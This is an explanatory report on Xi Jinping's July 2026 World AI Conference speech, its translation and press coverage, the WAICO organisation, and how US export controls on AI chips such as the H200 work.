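# Xi Jinping's July 2026 charge that national security is being "overstretched" in AI, and the US export controls it was taken to mean

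## What Xi said in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping, the president of China, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech on how countries should govern artificial intelligence (AI), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). He asked other governments to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". "Overstretching" is the official English translation of 泛化 (*fanhua*), and the complaint is that a state labels ordinary trade or technology a security matter to restrict it. Xi did not name a state, but news organisations took him to mean the United States, which limits the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China, citing national security.

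Whether the complaint is fair depends on what those limits do, why Washington imposes them, and what Xi claimed. His wording is less specific than a reader of the headlines would expect.

### The conference and the new organisation

The World AI Conference (WAIC) has taken place in Shanghai each year since 2018. Chinese central government departments and the Shanghai city government run it with two national science bodies. Companies exhibit their products while officials attend a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. The 2026 conference ran from 17 to 20 July and drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

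Xi was the first Chinese president to speak at the conference in person, according to The Next Web's *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* (2026). Premier Li Qiang had given the opening address a year earlier. The other four speakers at the ceremony were President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, Prime Minister Hun Manet of Cambodia, Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul of Thailand, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026).

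Xi also had a new institution to present, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Li had proposed a world body for AI cooperation at the 2025 conference, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi spoke, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found it, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. WAICO is an intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. The Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists its aims as promoting international cooperation on AI and the global governance of AI. The founding members include twelve Asian and ten African countries, and the others include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Serbia and Belarus, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation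 body* (2026).

Sources disagree on whether the 29 signatories include China. In their Associated Press (AP) report *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026), Ng and Chan wrote that 29 countries signed "with China", which would make 30. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) counts China as one of the 29. Later figures support AP's count. Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). At his *Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun put the number of founding members at 38. Twenty-nine and eight make 37, so China is probably the 38th, unless another country joined in between.

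Xi told the conference that WAICO had "come into being". In July its agreement had been signed, but the organisation was not yet operating. China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement only on 6 November, the state news agency Xinhua reported in *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Guo said that China was taking the lead in ratifying and that work remained to get the organisation running.

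### Export controls and AI chips

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology to certain places or users without a government licence. Governments have long applied such rules to weapons and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on dual-use goods. It can grant a licence, refuse one or attach conditions.

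An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Training a model consists mostly of multiplying huge grids of numbers and adjusting the model a little after each round. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip, such as the H200 from the American company Nvidia, does many thousands at once. Developers link tens of thousands of these chips together to train a leading model. The amount of calculation available to a developer is its *compute*. A developer with less compute must train smaller models, wait longer, or find more efficient methods.

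Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell its most powerful AI chips to China. Washington justifies the restrictions on national security grounds, as Hürriyet Daily News noted in *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026). But the same chip can help design a weapon, run a customer-service chatbot or read hospital scans. A government that restricts the chip to prevent the first use also restricts the other two, and it is easy to see why the buyer's government would call that overstretching.

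### The security sentence

The Foreign Affairs Office of Yunnan province published the speech in Chinese and English, paragraph by paragraph, and its English agrees with Xinhua's full text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026). Xi made four "observations" at the core of the speech. In the first he called for openness and innovation, in the second for AI that is "secure and controllable", in the third for respect between civilisations, and in the fourth for better global governance.

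The sentence about national security closes Xi's second observation, which is about the dangers of AI. A complaint about trade restrictions would have fit more naturally in the first, where he encourages "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In the second, he asks countries to take the technology's risks seriously and to build laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI stays under human control. He then says countries should also oppose two things done in the name of security.

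AP made its own translation of the passage. The table shows the Chinese beside both English versions and includes the "solo performance" line from later in the speech.

| Passage | Chinese | Official English | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security sentence, first half | 泛化国家安全概念 | "overstretching the national security concept" | "overstretching the concept of national security" |
| Security sentence, second half | 把本国安全凌驾于他国安全之上 | "placing one country's security over that of others" | "placing one's own security above that of other countries" |
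| "Solo performance" line | 某个国家的独奏 … 全球合作的交响 | "a solo performance by a single country, but a symphony of international cooperation" | "a solo performance by any single country but rather a symphony of global cooperation" |

The verb in the first half, 泛化, means to generalise or broaden. Chinese computer scientists use it neutrally for a model's ability to handle cases that were not in its training data. "Overstretching" makes the criticism explicit, which is fair to how Xi used the word. In either language, the charge is that the concept has been stretched too far, which implies that it has some proper extent. Xi had just spent several sentences on risks that he thinks do call for security measures.

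The English version also obscures how closely the sentence is tied to what comes before it, because Chinese uses one word, 安全 (*anquan*), for both "safety" and "security". The word occurs five times in the second observation: twice about making AI itself safe, once in "national security", and twice in the comparison between one's own security and other countries'. The Chinese paragraph therefore has a single subject, and its last sentence sets a limit on how far governments may take it. In English, that sentence reads like a remark about geopolitics at the end of a paragraph on AI safety.

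The second half of the sentence, about placing one's own security above that of others, gets less attention and is a different complaint. Overstretching concerns what a state calls a security matter, while the second half concerns how much weight a state gives its neighbours' security when security really is at stake. A government can do either without the other. Refusing to sell a chip that the buyer's army would use to design missiles puts the seller's security first but hardly stretches the concept. A government that calls imported furniture a threat in order to protect its own furniture makers stretches the concept a long way without making anyone less secure. Taken literally, the second half sets a much harder standard to meet, since most of what any defence ministry does puts its own country first.

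The official English is milder here than the Chinese. The verb 凌驾 (*lingjia*) suggests riding over someone or setting oneself above them, which neither "over" nor "above" fully conveys. AP's "one's own security" is closer than the official "one country's security" to the Chinese 本国, which means "one's own country", whichever country that is. An English reader can easily connect the official wording with the "single country" of the later line and take it as a second hint at the same culprit. The Chinese doesn't create that link, because the two passages use different expressions.

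AP also keeps a noun that the official translators dropped. Xi asked countries to oppose the *practice* (做法) of doing these things, which implies that somebody is already doing them. The official English opens the sentence with "In the meantime", as if the appeal held only until better rules arrive. The Chinese 同时 means "at the same time", and the translators render it that way elsewhere in the speech. The full English text joins the two halves of the appeal with "and", while Xinhua's summary, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), uses "or". The Chinese has only the punctuation mark that separates items in a list. The difference matters little, since Xi wanted countries to oppose both.

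### The "solo performance" line

The other much-quoted line, which contrasts a solo with a symphony, comes several paragraphs later, after the four observations. By then Xi had described the growth of China's AI industry and listed the country's diplomatic initiatives on AI, ending with its proposal for WAICO. He then quoted a Chinese saying that one string makes no music and one tree makes no forest, drew the contrast, and announced in the next sentence that WAICO had come into being. In context, the line introduces the organisation, and its immediate message is that other countries should join in.

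The line may also be a veiled criticism. The Chinese phrase for the soloist, 某个国家, can mean "some country or other", but speakers also use 某 for a particular party they prefer not to name, much as an English speaker might say "a certain country". The official translation, "a single country", loses this second sense, and AP's "any single country" goes further by turning the phrase into a general rule. A Chinese listener could more easily take the line as a reference to the United States than a reader of either translation could.

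The foreign ministry left the metaphor of the solo and the symphony out of its summary of the speech. It kept the announcement of WAICO and, almost word for word, the sentence on overstretching national security. A figure of speech is an obvious thing to cut from a summary, but the choice still suggests that the ministry regarded the sentence on overstretching as a statement of policy and the metaphor as decoration.

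Immediately after this, Xi said that over the next five years China will give developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and set up AI application centres with six regional and political groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. He said China will also bring an AI weather-warning system called MAZU into use in 30 countries, but he did not promise any chips or computing capacity.

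### What the speech leaves out

Several news reports had Xi saying that no single country should dominate or monopolise AI. Ng and Chan wrote that he said AI "should not be dominated by any single nation", and The Next Web used "monopolise" in its headline. Neither verb appears in the official English text, and the Chinese has no equivalent of either. The paraphrases are a reasonable reading of Xi's remark about a soloist, but they shift its meaning. Xi said that AI development should not be the work of one country. A warning against domination is about what a country does with its lead over others, which is closer to the subject of chip controls than anything in that part of the speech.

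Xi referred to the United States once, in a friendly context, when he opened by recalling the workshop at Dartmouth, in New Hampshire, where young scholars first proposed the concept of artificial intelligence seventy years before. He did not connect the country with his complaint about security. He also did not mention chips, export controls, licences, sanctions or technological self-reliance, China's policy of making at home the technology that others could withhold. He came closest to discussing who gets access to AI in his fourth observation, when he warned against "new historical injustice in AI", but he was speaking there of poorer countries and their need for help.

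Xi had a diplomatic reason not to name the United States. President Donald Trump had visited Beijing in mid-May, and the two governments had since agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, as Ng and Chan reported. By being indirect, Xi could repeat what they called "a longstanding Chinese complaint" without openly aiming it at Washington. The subject he avoided, US export controls, was easier to see in the exhibition halls, where Huawei, the Chinese technology company, was showing the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a computing cluster that runs without Nvidia's best chips.

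The larger omission is that Xi gave no example of overstretching and no test for telling it from a legitimate security measure. Near the end he asked that the oversight of AI be "precise and effective", but he was talking about how governments regulate the technology, not about trade. A reader cannot tell from the speech alone whether a licence requirement for one type of chip is an overstretch, or whether it becomes one only when the rule covers older chips, civilian buyers, or data centres in third countries. Xi also addressed his appeal to all countries, so on its face it covers any government that restricts AI in the name of security, including his own.

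## How AP, NPR and The Next Web reported the remarks

Xi gave no example of overstretching, so reporters supplied their own, most often US restrictions on technology. Their stories tend to combine three separate claims: that Xi meant the United States, that he meant its controls on AI chips in particular, and that those controls are driving China towards technological self-reliance. Evidence for the first two has to come from what Xi and his government have said. The third is about the Chinese economy and doesn't depend on the speech.

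### The AP story and NPR's copy of it

AP published its story at 05:38 UTC on 17 July, early afternoon in Shanghai. ABC News' *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) preserves an early version. In the second paragraph, Ng and Chan wrote that American-led restrictions had cut China off from leading technologies, "spurring China's efforts to build its own know-how". This is their own statement, but it directly follows their paraphrase of Xi, so a hurried reader could take it for his. They gave no source or figure for it and did not specify the technologies. The words "chip" and "export control" do not appear in the story, and the closest thing to an explanation is a hyperlink to another AP article, about AI chips.

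By 07:45 UTC AP had a new headline, and by late morning in New York its clients were running a longer text.

| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| End of the headline | "as US curbs squeeze China's tech access" | "chides US for its curbs on tech sharing" |
| Term for US-China competition | "tech race" | "rivalry" |
| Subheadings | None | Three: on overstretching, on WAICO as a response to the US, and on self-reliance |
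| Outside analyst | None | George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy |
| US complaints about Chinese AI | None | Accusations that Chinese developers trained models on the outputs of American ones |

The new headline made a stronger claim about Xi. The early one gave US restrictions as background to the speech, while the later one said he had rebuked a country he had avoided naming. The main new support for it in the text was a comment from Chen, who was at the conference and told AP that China "will not let America be the monopoly of AI technology". This was Chen's interpretation, not a quotation from Xi. Other editors drew different conclusions from the same reporting. Fortune ran the longer text by Ng and Chan as *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (2026). Two days after the speech, the New Zealand broadcaster TVNZ carried the story as the Associated Press' *China's Xi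 chides US for its curbs on tech and AI sharing* (2026).

The paragraphs under the subheading "China's advanced tech showcased as it steps up self-reliance" only partly support it. Ng and Chan described Huawei's computing cluster, the priority that China's five-year plan gives to AI, and Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot had released to coincide with the conference. These details are evidence that China is good at AI and wants to be better, but they don't show that US restrictions are the reason.

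NPR, the American public radio network, published *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) at 07:17 UTC. The article credits AP and reproduces the early version of AP's story word for word, so it is not a second source for any of this. NPR did not take up AP's later additions, but it used the sentence about "spurring" as the summary below the headline, which made the claim that Ng and Chan supported least one of the first things an NPR reader saw. A record of changes to the page shows that NPR's editors later placed the story in a series called "U.S. vs. China".

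### The Next Web's version

The Next Web, a technology news site, was more explicit about Xi's target. It said he had used the speech to "needle Washington without naming it", and that his remark on overstretching was "widely read as a swipe at American export controls". It did not say who had read it that way. Unlike AP, it specified the controls, describing them as restrictions on China's access to the most advanced chips. It said Washington had spent two years on them, although they were nearly four years old by then.

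The Next Web claimed much less than AP about self-reliance. Its story does not use the term or report that US controls push China to make its own chips. The closest it came was mentioning, as a detail from the exhibition, that Huawei had built its new cluster to run without Nvidia's top chips. It also said that China had narrowed the gap with American laboratories faster than many in Washington expected, but gave no cause. The Chinese response to the controls that it described was retaliation, with Beijing "weighing curbs of its own" on foreign access to leading Chinese models.

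It focused mainly on how China was presenting itself to poorer countries as a patron of open and shared technology. It was sceptical about that too, remarking that a symphony "still needs a conductor" and that Xi plainly wanted Beijing to be the one.

### Did Xi mean the United States?

Xi was almost certainly referring to the United States, and the best evidence comes from his own government. On 17 November, asked about a new US rule on chip shipments to companies in five other countries, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United States had "repeatedly overstretched the concept of national security" and abused export controls, according to *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026), a Xinhua report. Xi had used the same phrase without naming the United States. Guo spoke four months after Xi, but AP had already called Xi's remark "a longstanding Chinese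 complaint".

Other observers thought the rest of the speech had the same target. In *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, Zheng (2026) noted that Xi "did not openly reference the United States" but found the challenge to American dominance unmistakable. In *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan (2026) called the "solo performance" line "a pointed reference to the U.S. approach". American officials had made that interpretation easy. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), in The National, reported that a State Department representative had spoken in June of "ensuring American technology dominance".

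The timing of Xi's speech is weaker evidence than it looks that his complaint was a reply to President Trump. Ma (2026) reported in *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era*, for the South China Morning Post (SCMP), that shortly before Xi spoke, Trump had accused China on national television of the "largest compromise of election data in history". But heads of state rarely write such a speech on the morning they give it, and the complaint was an old one.

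The United States may not have been Xi's only target, though. In the AFP report *China's Xi says AI should not be dominated by one country*, Ehret (2026) gave a different background, writing that both the United States and the European Union had restricted imports of Chinese technology on national security grounds. Premier Li Qiang had also referred to more than one country at the previous year's conference, when he warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, according to Sobhan (2025) in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*.

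### Did he mean chip controls?

Guo's answer in November shows that the Chinese government counts chip controls as overstretching, but because Guo was answering a question about chips, it does not show that Xi was thinking mainly of them in July. Several other measures fit Xi's words just as well.

The restrictions Ehret had in mind limit what Chinese companies can sell abroad, whereas US export controls on chips limit what they can buy. Ehret did not mention the chip controls. DW's report that day, which drew on AFP, gave the same background about imports.

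Washington had also begun to restrict access to AI models themselves. On 12 June, five weeks before the speech, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the head of the American AI company Anthropic that its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, would come under export controls. The order applied everywhere outside the United States and to foreigners inside it. Anthropic responded by cutting off all its customers, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Lutnick had extended export control law to the mere use of a model, which Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called unprecedented. The administration had reversed the order by the time Xi spoke.

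In SCMP's live coverage, *Xi Jinping calls for 'openness', opposes 'one country' rule in AI*, Ma, Feng and Liu (2026) wrote that Washington was limiting foreigners' use of the best American models as well as sales of advanced chips. Ehret also mentioned "tussles" between Washington and American laboratories over who controls access to the best technology.

The Anthropic order fits Xi's sentence better than the chip controls do in some ways. He complained of overstretching "in the field of AI", and the order concerned AI models themselves, while the chip controls concern the hardware that runs them. The order also applied to all foreigners, including those from friendly countries, so many of the governments represented in the hall had a recent grievance of their own. Zweifel-Keegan thought China was taking advantage of the reaction. But the chip controls have lasted far longer and matter much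 more to China, which was making its complaint before the Anthropic order.

The vaguest description in the press, Ma's, may also be the most accurate. Ma wrote that Xi was "taking aim at the growing securitisation of the technology", meaning the habit of treating it as a security matter, and mentioned export controls and corporate blacklists as background. That covers chips without claiming that Xi singled them out. *China's Xi pushes global AI governance, warns of national barriers* (2026), from MLex, a news service for regulatory specialists, led with the other half of Xi's sentence, about countries that put their own security above that of others.

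### The claim about self-reliance

Xi did not mention self-reliance in Shanghai, so it was the journalists who linked it to US controls. AP stated the link as a fact. SCMP's live report came close to doing so, saying that Beijing had "accelerated its drive for tech self-reliance" as Washington maintained its restrictions, though "as" can mean only that the two happened at the same time.

DW was more careful in a later article on the chip controls, which said the restrictions pushed Beijing to move faster towards a goal it had already set in Made in China 2025, an earlier industrial plan. By that account, AP's "spurring" is defensible only if it means that the controls sped the policy up, not that they started it.

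In a December 2025 report for NPR, John Ruwitch (2025) quoted an analyst who said the Chinese government had spent six months telling technology companies not to buy certain American chips, so that they would build up Chinese suppliers instead. A company that switched to domestic chips for this reason did so on Beijing's orders, regardless of what Washington would have allowed it to buy.

### What specialists noticed instead

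For *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, DigiChina, a Stanford-based project on Chinese technology policy, asked five specialists about the conference. None discussed US chip controls or the sentence on overstretching.

Two analysts focused on safety. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified Xi's reference to "loss of control" (失控), the risk that AI systems escape human direction, as his first known mention of that danger for AI specifically. She doubted that he meant the same thing as Western safety researchers, since Chinese officials also use "control" to mean political control and a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group noted that Xi gave prominence to AI's risks, which Chinese leaders used to leave to the end of their remarks. She connected the change to the progress of Chinese models, saying that safety seemed a distant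 problem while they lagged but matters more now that they are near the frontier and Beijing wants to lead internationally.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China focused on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and adapt. Some observers had expected Chinese companies to stop releasing such models, because training them is expensive and powerful ones are risky to give away. Schaefer took the speech as a sign that Beijing is not ready to stop, since free models make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, pointed out that Xi addressed much of the speech, including his promises, to countries without leading AI laboratories, which is most of the world, rather than to Washington. She was not convinced that Beijing would keep those promises where its political interests were at stake. The fifth contributor, Samm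 Sacks of New America, reported that the smaller sessions dealt with practical questions about AI agents, such as whether they should bear legal liability.

Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) similarly emphasized a strategy of winning over developing countries with cheap, capable models and then writing the international rules with their support.

The reporters may be right about the overstretching remark even though the specialists did not discuss it. Specialists in Chinese policy have heard that complaint many times and have little to say about it, so a new phrase about losing control of AI is more worth their attention. Still, anyone who knew the speech only from AP or The Next Web would overestimate how much of it concerned American restrictions.

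### WAICO and Pax Silica

In the AP story, Chen said WAICO can be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led group of governments that cooperate on the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries founded Pax Silica in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean, who defends the group, acknowledged that critics have called it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

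China cannot have conceived WAICO as a reply to Pax Silica, because Li Qiang proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025, five months before Pax Silica existed. Beijing may have come to see it that way later. The two bodies also do different work, since Pax Silica deals mainly with materials and hardware, whereas Zweifel-Keegan placed WAICO "higher up the tech stack", closer to the models and the rules for using them. If Xi was thinking of Pax Silica when he criticised a "solo performance", the phrase fits poorly, because the group has some two dozen members.

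Chen's newsletter article *AI Diplomacy Divides the World* (2026) went further, describing "rival camps" that would probably force countries to choose sides. Fortune's *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (2026) likewise described "two competing world orders". Caixin Global's *The asymmetric fracture of global AI* (2026) said that neither group was a settled bloc yet, but reported that Washington had warned signatories of the statement on AI access that they could not belong to both. Kazakhstan already belongs to both, as The National listed it among Pax Silica's members in June and it signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

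## How US restrictions on AI chips work

The chip controls are licensing rules that BIS has rewritten several times since 2022, sometimes tightening them and sometimes loosening them. By the time Xi spoke in July 2026, an American company had some chance of getting a license to sell Nvidia's H200 to a Chinese firm, which had not been true a year earlier. Four months later, BIS made it harder for Chinese firms to rent H200s in Malaysia.

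### How a licence requirement works

BIS keeps a list of dual-use products, and each product's code determines where a company may send it without a licence. The most powerful AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have the code 4A090. Before shipping either, a company has to check whether the destination country, the recipient or the intended use requires a licence from BIS, and get one if so. This duty falls on the shipper, not the buyer, and covers shipments between two foreign countries as well as exports from the United States.

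For AI chips, the restricted destinations include Macau and a group of countries under US arms embargoes, which the regulations call Country Group D:5. That group includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Exporters need a licence whether the buyer is military or civilian, so sending an H200 chip to a hospital in Chengdu requires one.

BIS and other government agencies then judge the application under one of two policies. Under a *presumption of denial*, they refuse it unless the applicant shows that an exception is justified. Under *case-by-case review*, they weigh each application without that presumption, though they can still refuse it. Much of the argument in Washington about the H200 has been over which policy should apply, since exporters need a licence under either one.

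### Chips made outside the United States

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. US export controls apply to the chip there through the *foreign direct product rule*. The rule covers a product made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is the direct product of such technology or software. Practically every factory that can make advanced chips depends on American machines or design software, so the rule covers almost all advanced chips, including those designed by non-American companies.

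A factory making a chip to a customer's design may not know what the chip is for, and a Chinese designer has a reason not to say. BIS therefore requires factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026, it removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption for designers in restricted countries, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the international law firm Morrison Foerster.

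### Measuring a chip

The rules need a number that separates an AI chip from an ordinary processor, and BIS uses *total processing performance* (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers used

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. A chip can do more operations a second on shorter numbers, so a count of operations alone would depend on which format the manufacturer advertised. Multiplying by the bit length largely cancels this out. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It does half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, so the TPP is the same. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest figure is used.

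The regulations write the formula with an extra factor of two because they count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Manufacturers count these as two operations, so the speeds on their data sheets need no doubling. Nvidia also advertises a speed for the H200 that is twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip half of its calculations because they involve zeros. TPP does not include this speedup.

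The main entry on the list, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H200's TPP is more than three times that threshold. The entry also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. Without that second test, a buyer could get the same computing power by using more, smaller chips.

### The rules from 2022 to 2025

BIS first restricted the chips through letters to Nvidia and its American competitor AMD in late August 2022. On 7 October it issued general rules for China and other highly controlled countries. These added advanced chips to the control list, restricted supplies for supercomputers and chip factories, and expanded the foreign direct product rules, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022).

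The 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia therefore slowed the connections on its A100 and H100 chips, without reducing their computing power, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of connection speed, so the A800 and H800 also needed a licence.

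Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with a TPP of about 2,370. The Trump administration began requiring licences for that chip too in April 2025, then said in July that it would grant them. The H200 has six to seven times the H20's TPP, so the later decision to consider selling it to China was a large change.

The most ambitious version of the controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, never came into operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world, with exceptions for destinations the US government trusted and a scheme for approving individual data centres in advance. It also put export controls on the *weights* of some advanced models, the numbers that a model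 learns in training and that are required to run it. These controls covered only "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights private (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025).

Companies were due to start complying with the AI diffusion rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS did not remove the text from the regulations until November 2026, so for eighteen months they required licences for sales to friendly countries, though BIS had said it would not demand these licences.

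### The January 2026 rule on the H200

On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved license applications for some chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this to chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

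Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read from and write to its memory. It matters most when a trained model is answering questions, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each piece of text it produces. A chip with a modest TPP but very fast memory could still be excellent for that work, and a limit on TPP alone would not restrict it.

The table compares the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, with two chips that BIS gives as examples of what qualifies. The chips' figures are rounded from the manufacturers' specifications.

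| | 8-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible for case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 ceiling | – | 21,000 | 6,500 | – |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The B200 fails both tests, and its TPP is about 70% over the ceiling, too far for Nvidia to fix with a small adjustment. AMD's chip is under the TPP ceiling by less than 1%. BIS appears to have set the ceilings just above the products it was willing to consider, instead of first working out how much computing power would be dangerous. Its summary of the rule describes the eligible chips as "the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents, as well as less advanced chips".

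An exporter whose chip is within the ceilings must also certify that it meets nine conditions. Several protect American customers. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any US order for its advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American buyers. Its total sales of a chip to China and Macau also may not exceed half its sales of that chip for use in the United States. BIS counts American sales from the chip's launch, so a chip that has sold well there has a large allowance. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American customers, it could sell up to 500,000 to China and Macau.

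The chips also must not be for military, intelligence or weapons uses, and the exporter must describe how the buyer will screen its customers and guard the building. If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Before shipment, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States to confirm that they are no more powerful than stated in the application.

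One condition also restricts the sharing of model weights. If a buyer rents out its H200s, neither the buyer nor its customers may share the weights of a model trained on them with anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Taken literally, that would stop a start-up that trained a model on rented H200s from releasing the weights for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do.

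The new policy covers only exports from the United States. A chip sent straight from Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial, so Nvidia has to bring its chips to the United States first. Washington collects a 25% tariff on them there, as the data-centre company Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) noted. BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year.

### Chinese companies outside China

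Since 17 November 2023, BIS has also required a licence when the recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, Macau or another D:5 country, wherever the chips are going. Otherwise, a Chinese company could easily avoid restrictions based only on destination by opening a subsidiary in Singapore and having the chips delivered there.

The AI Diffusion Rule unintentionally made this requirement uncertain. It moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a different part of the regulations, as part of a worldwide licence system. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing that system, exporters began to ask whether the older requirement still applied. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, stated that it did, and that a sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary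 abroad had needed a licence all along. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) also treated the guidance as a clarification of a rule that was still in force. However, BIS let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing chips they already had, until further notice.

Under the January rule, case-by-case review is open only to users located in China or Macau. A Chinese company can therefore have its application for H200s treated more favourably if the chips are for a data centre in Shanghai than if they are for one in Kuala Lumpur, where the presumption of denial still applies.

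BIS can also blacklist individual companies, whatever chips they want to buy. In 2025 it extended these restrictions to companies that blacklisted firms own, but that November it suspended the extension for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025).

### Renting chips in other countries

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could avoid these restrictions by renting computing power instead of buying chips. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore lawfully rent a Chinese developer the use of chips that nobody could ship to that developer without a licence. The House of Representatives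 voted 369 to 22 for a Remote Access Security Act to close this gap, Introl reported.

In mid-November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its own solution, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, when the official gazette published it. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the government's terminology, but it covers the same chips.

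The new rule controls the chips rather than the rental contract. A company needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre abroad that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Morrison Foerster put the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s (at a TPP of 15,832 each) or about 330 of the newer B200s. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which have a combined TPP of about 32 million. The threshold is a little over a third of that, so it allows ordinary business computing and small models but not the training of a leading one.

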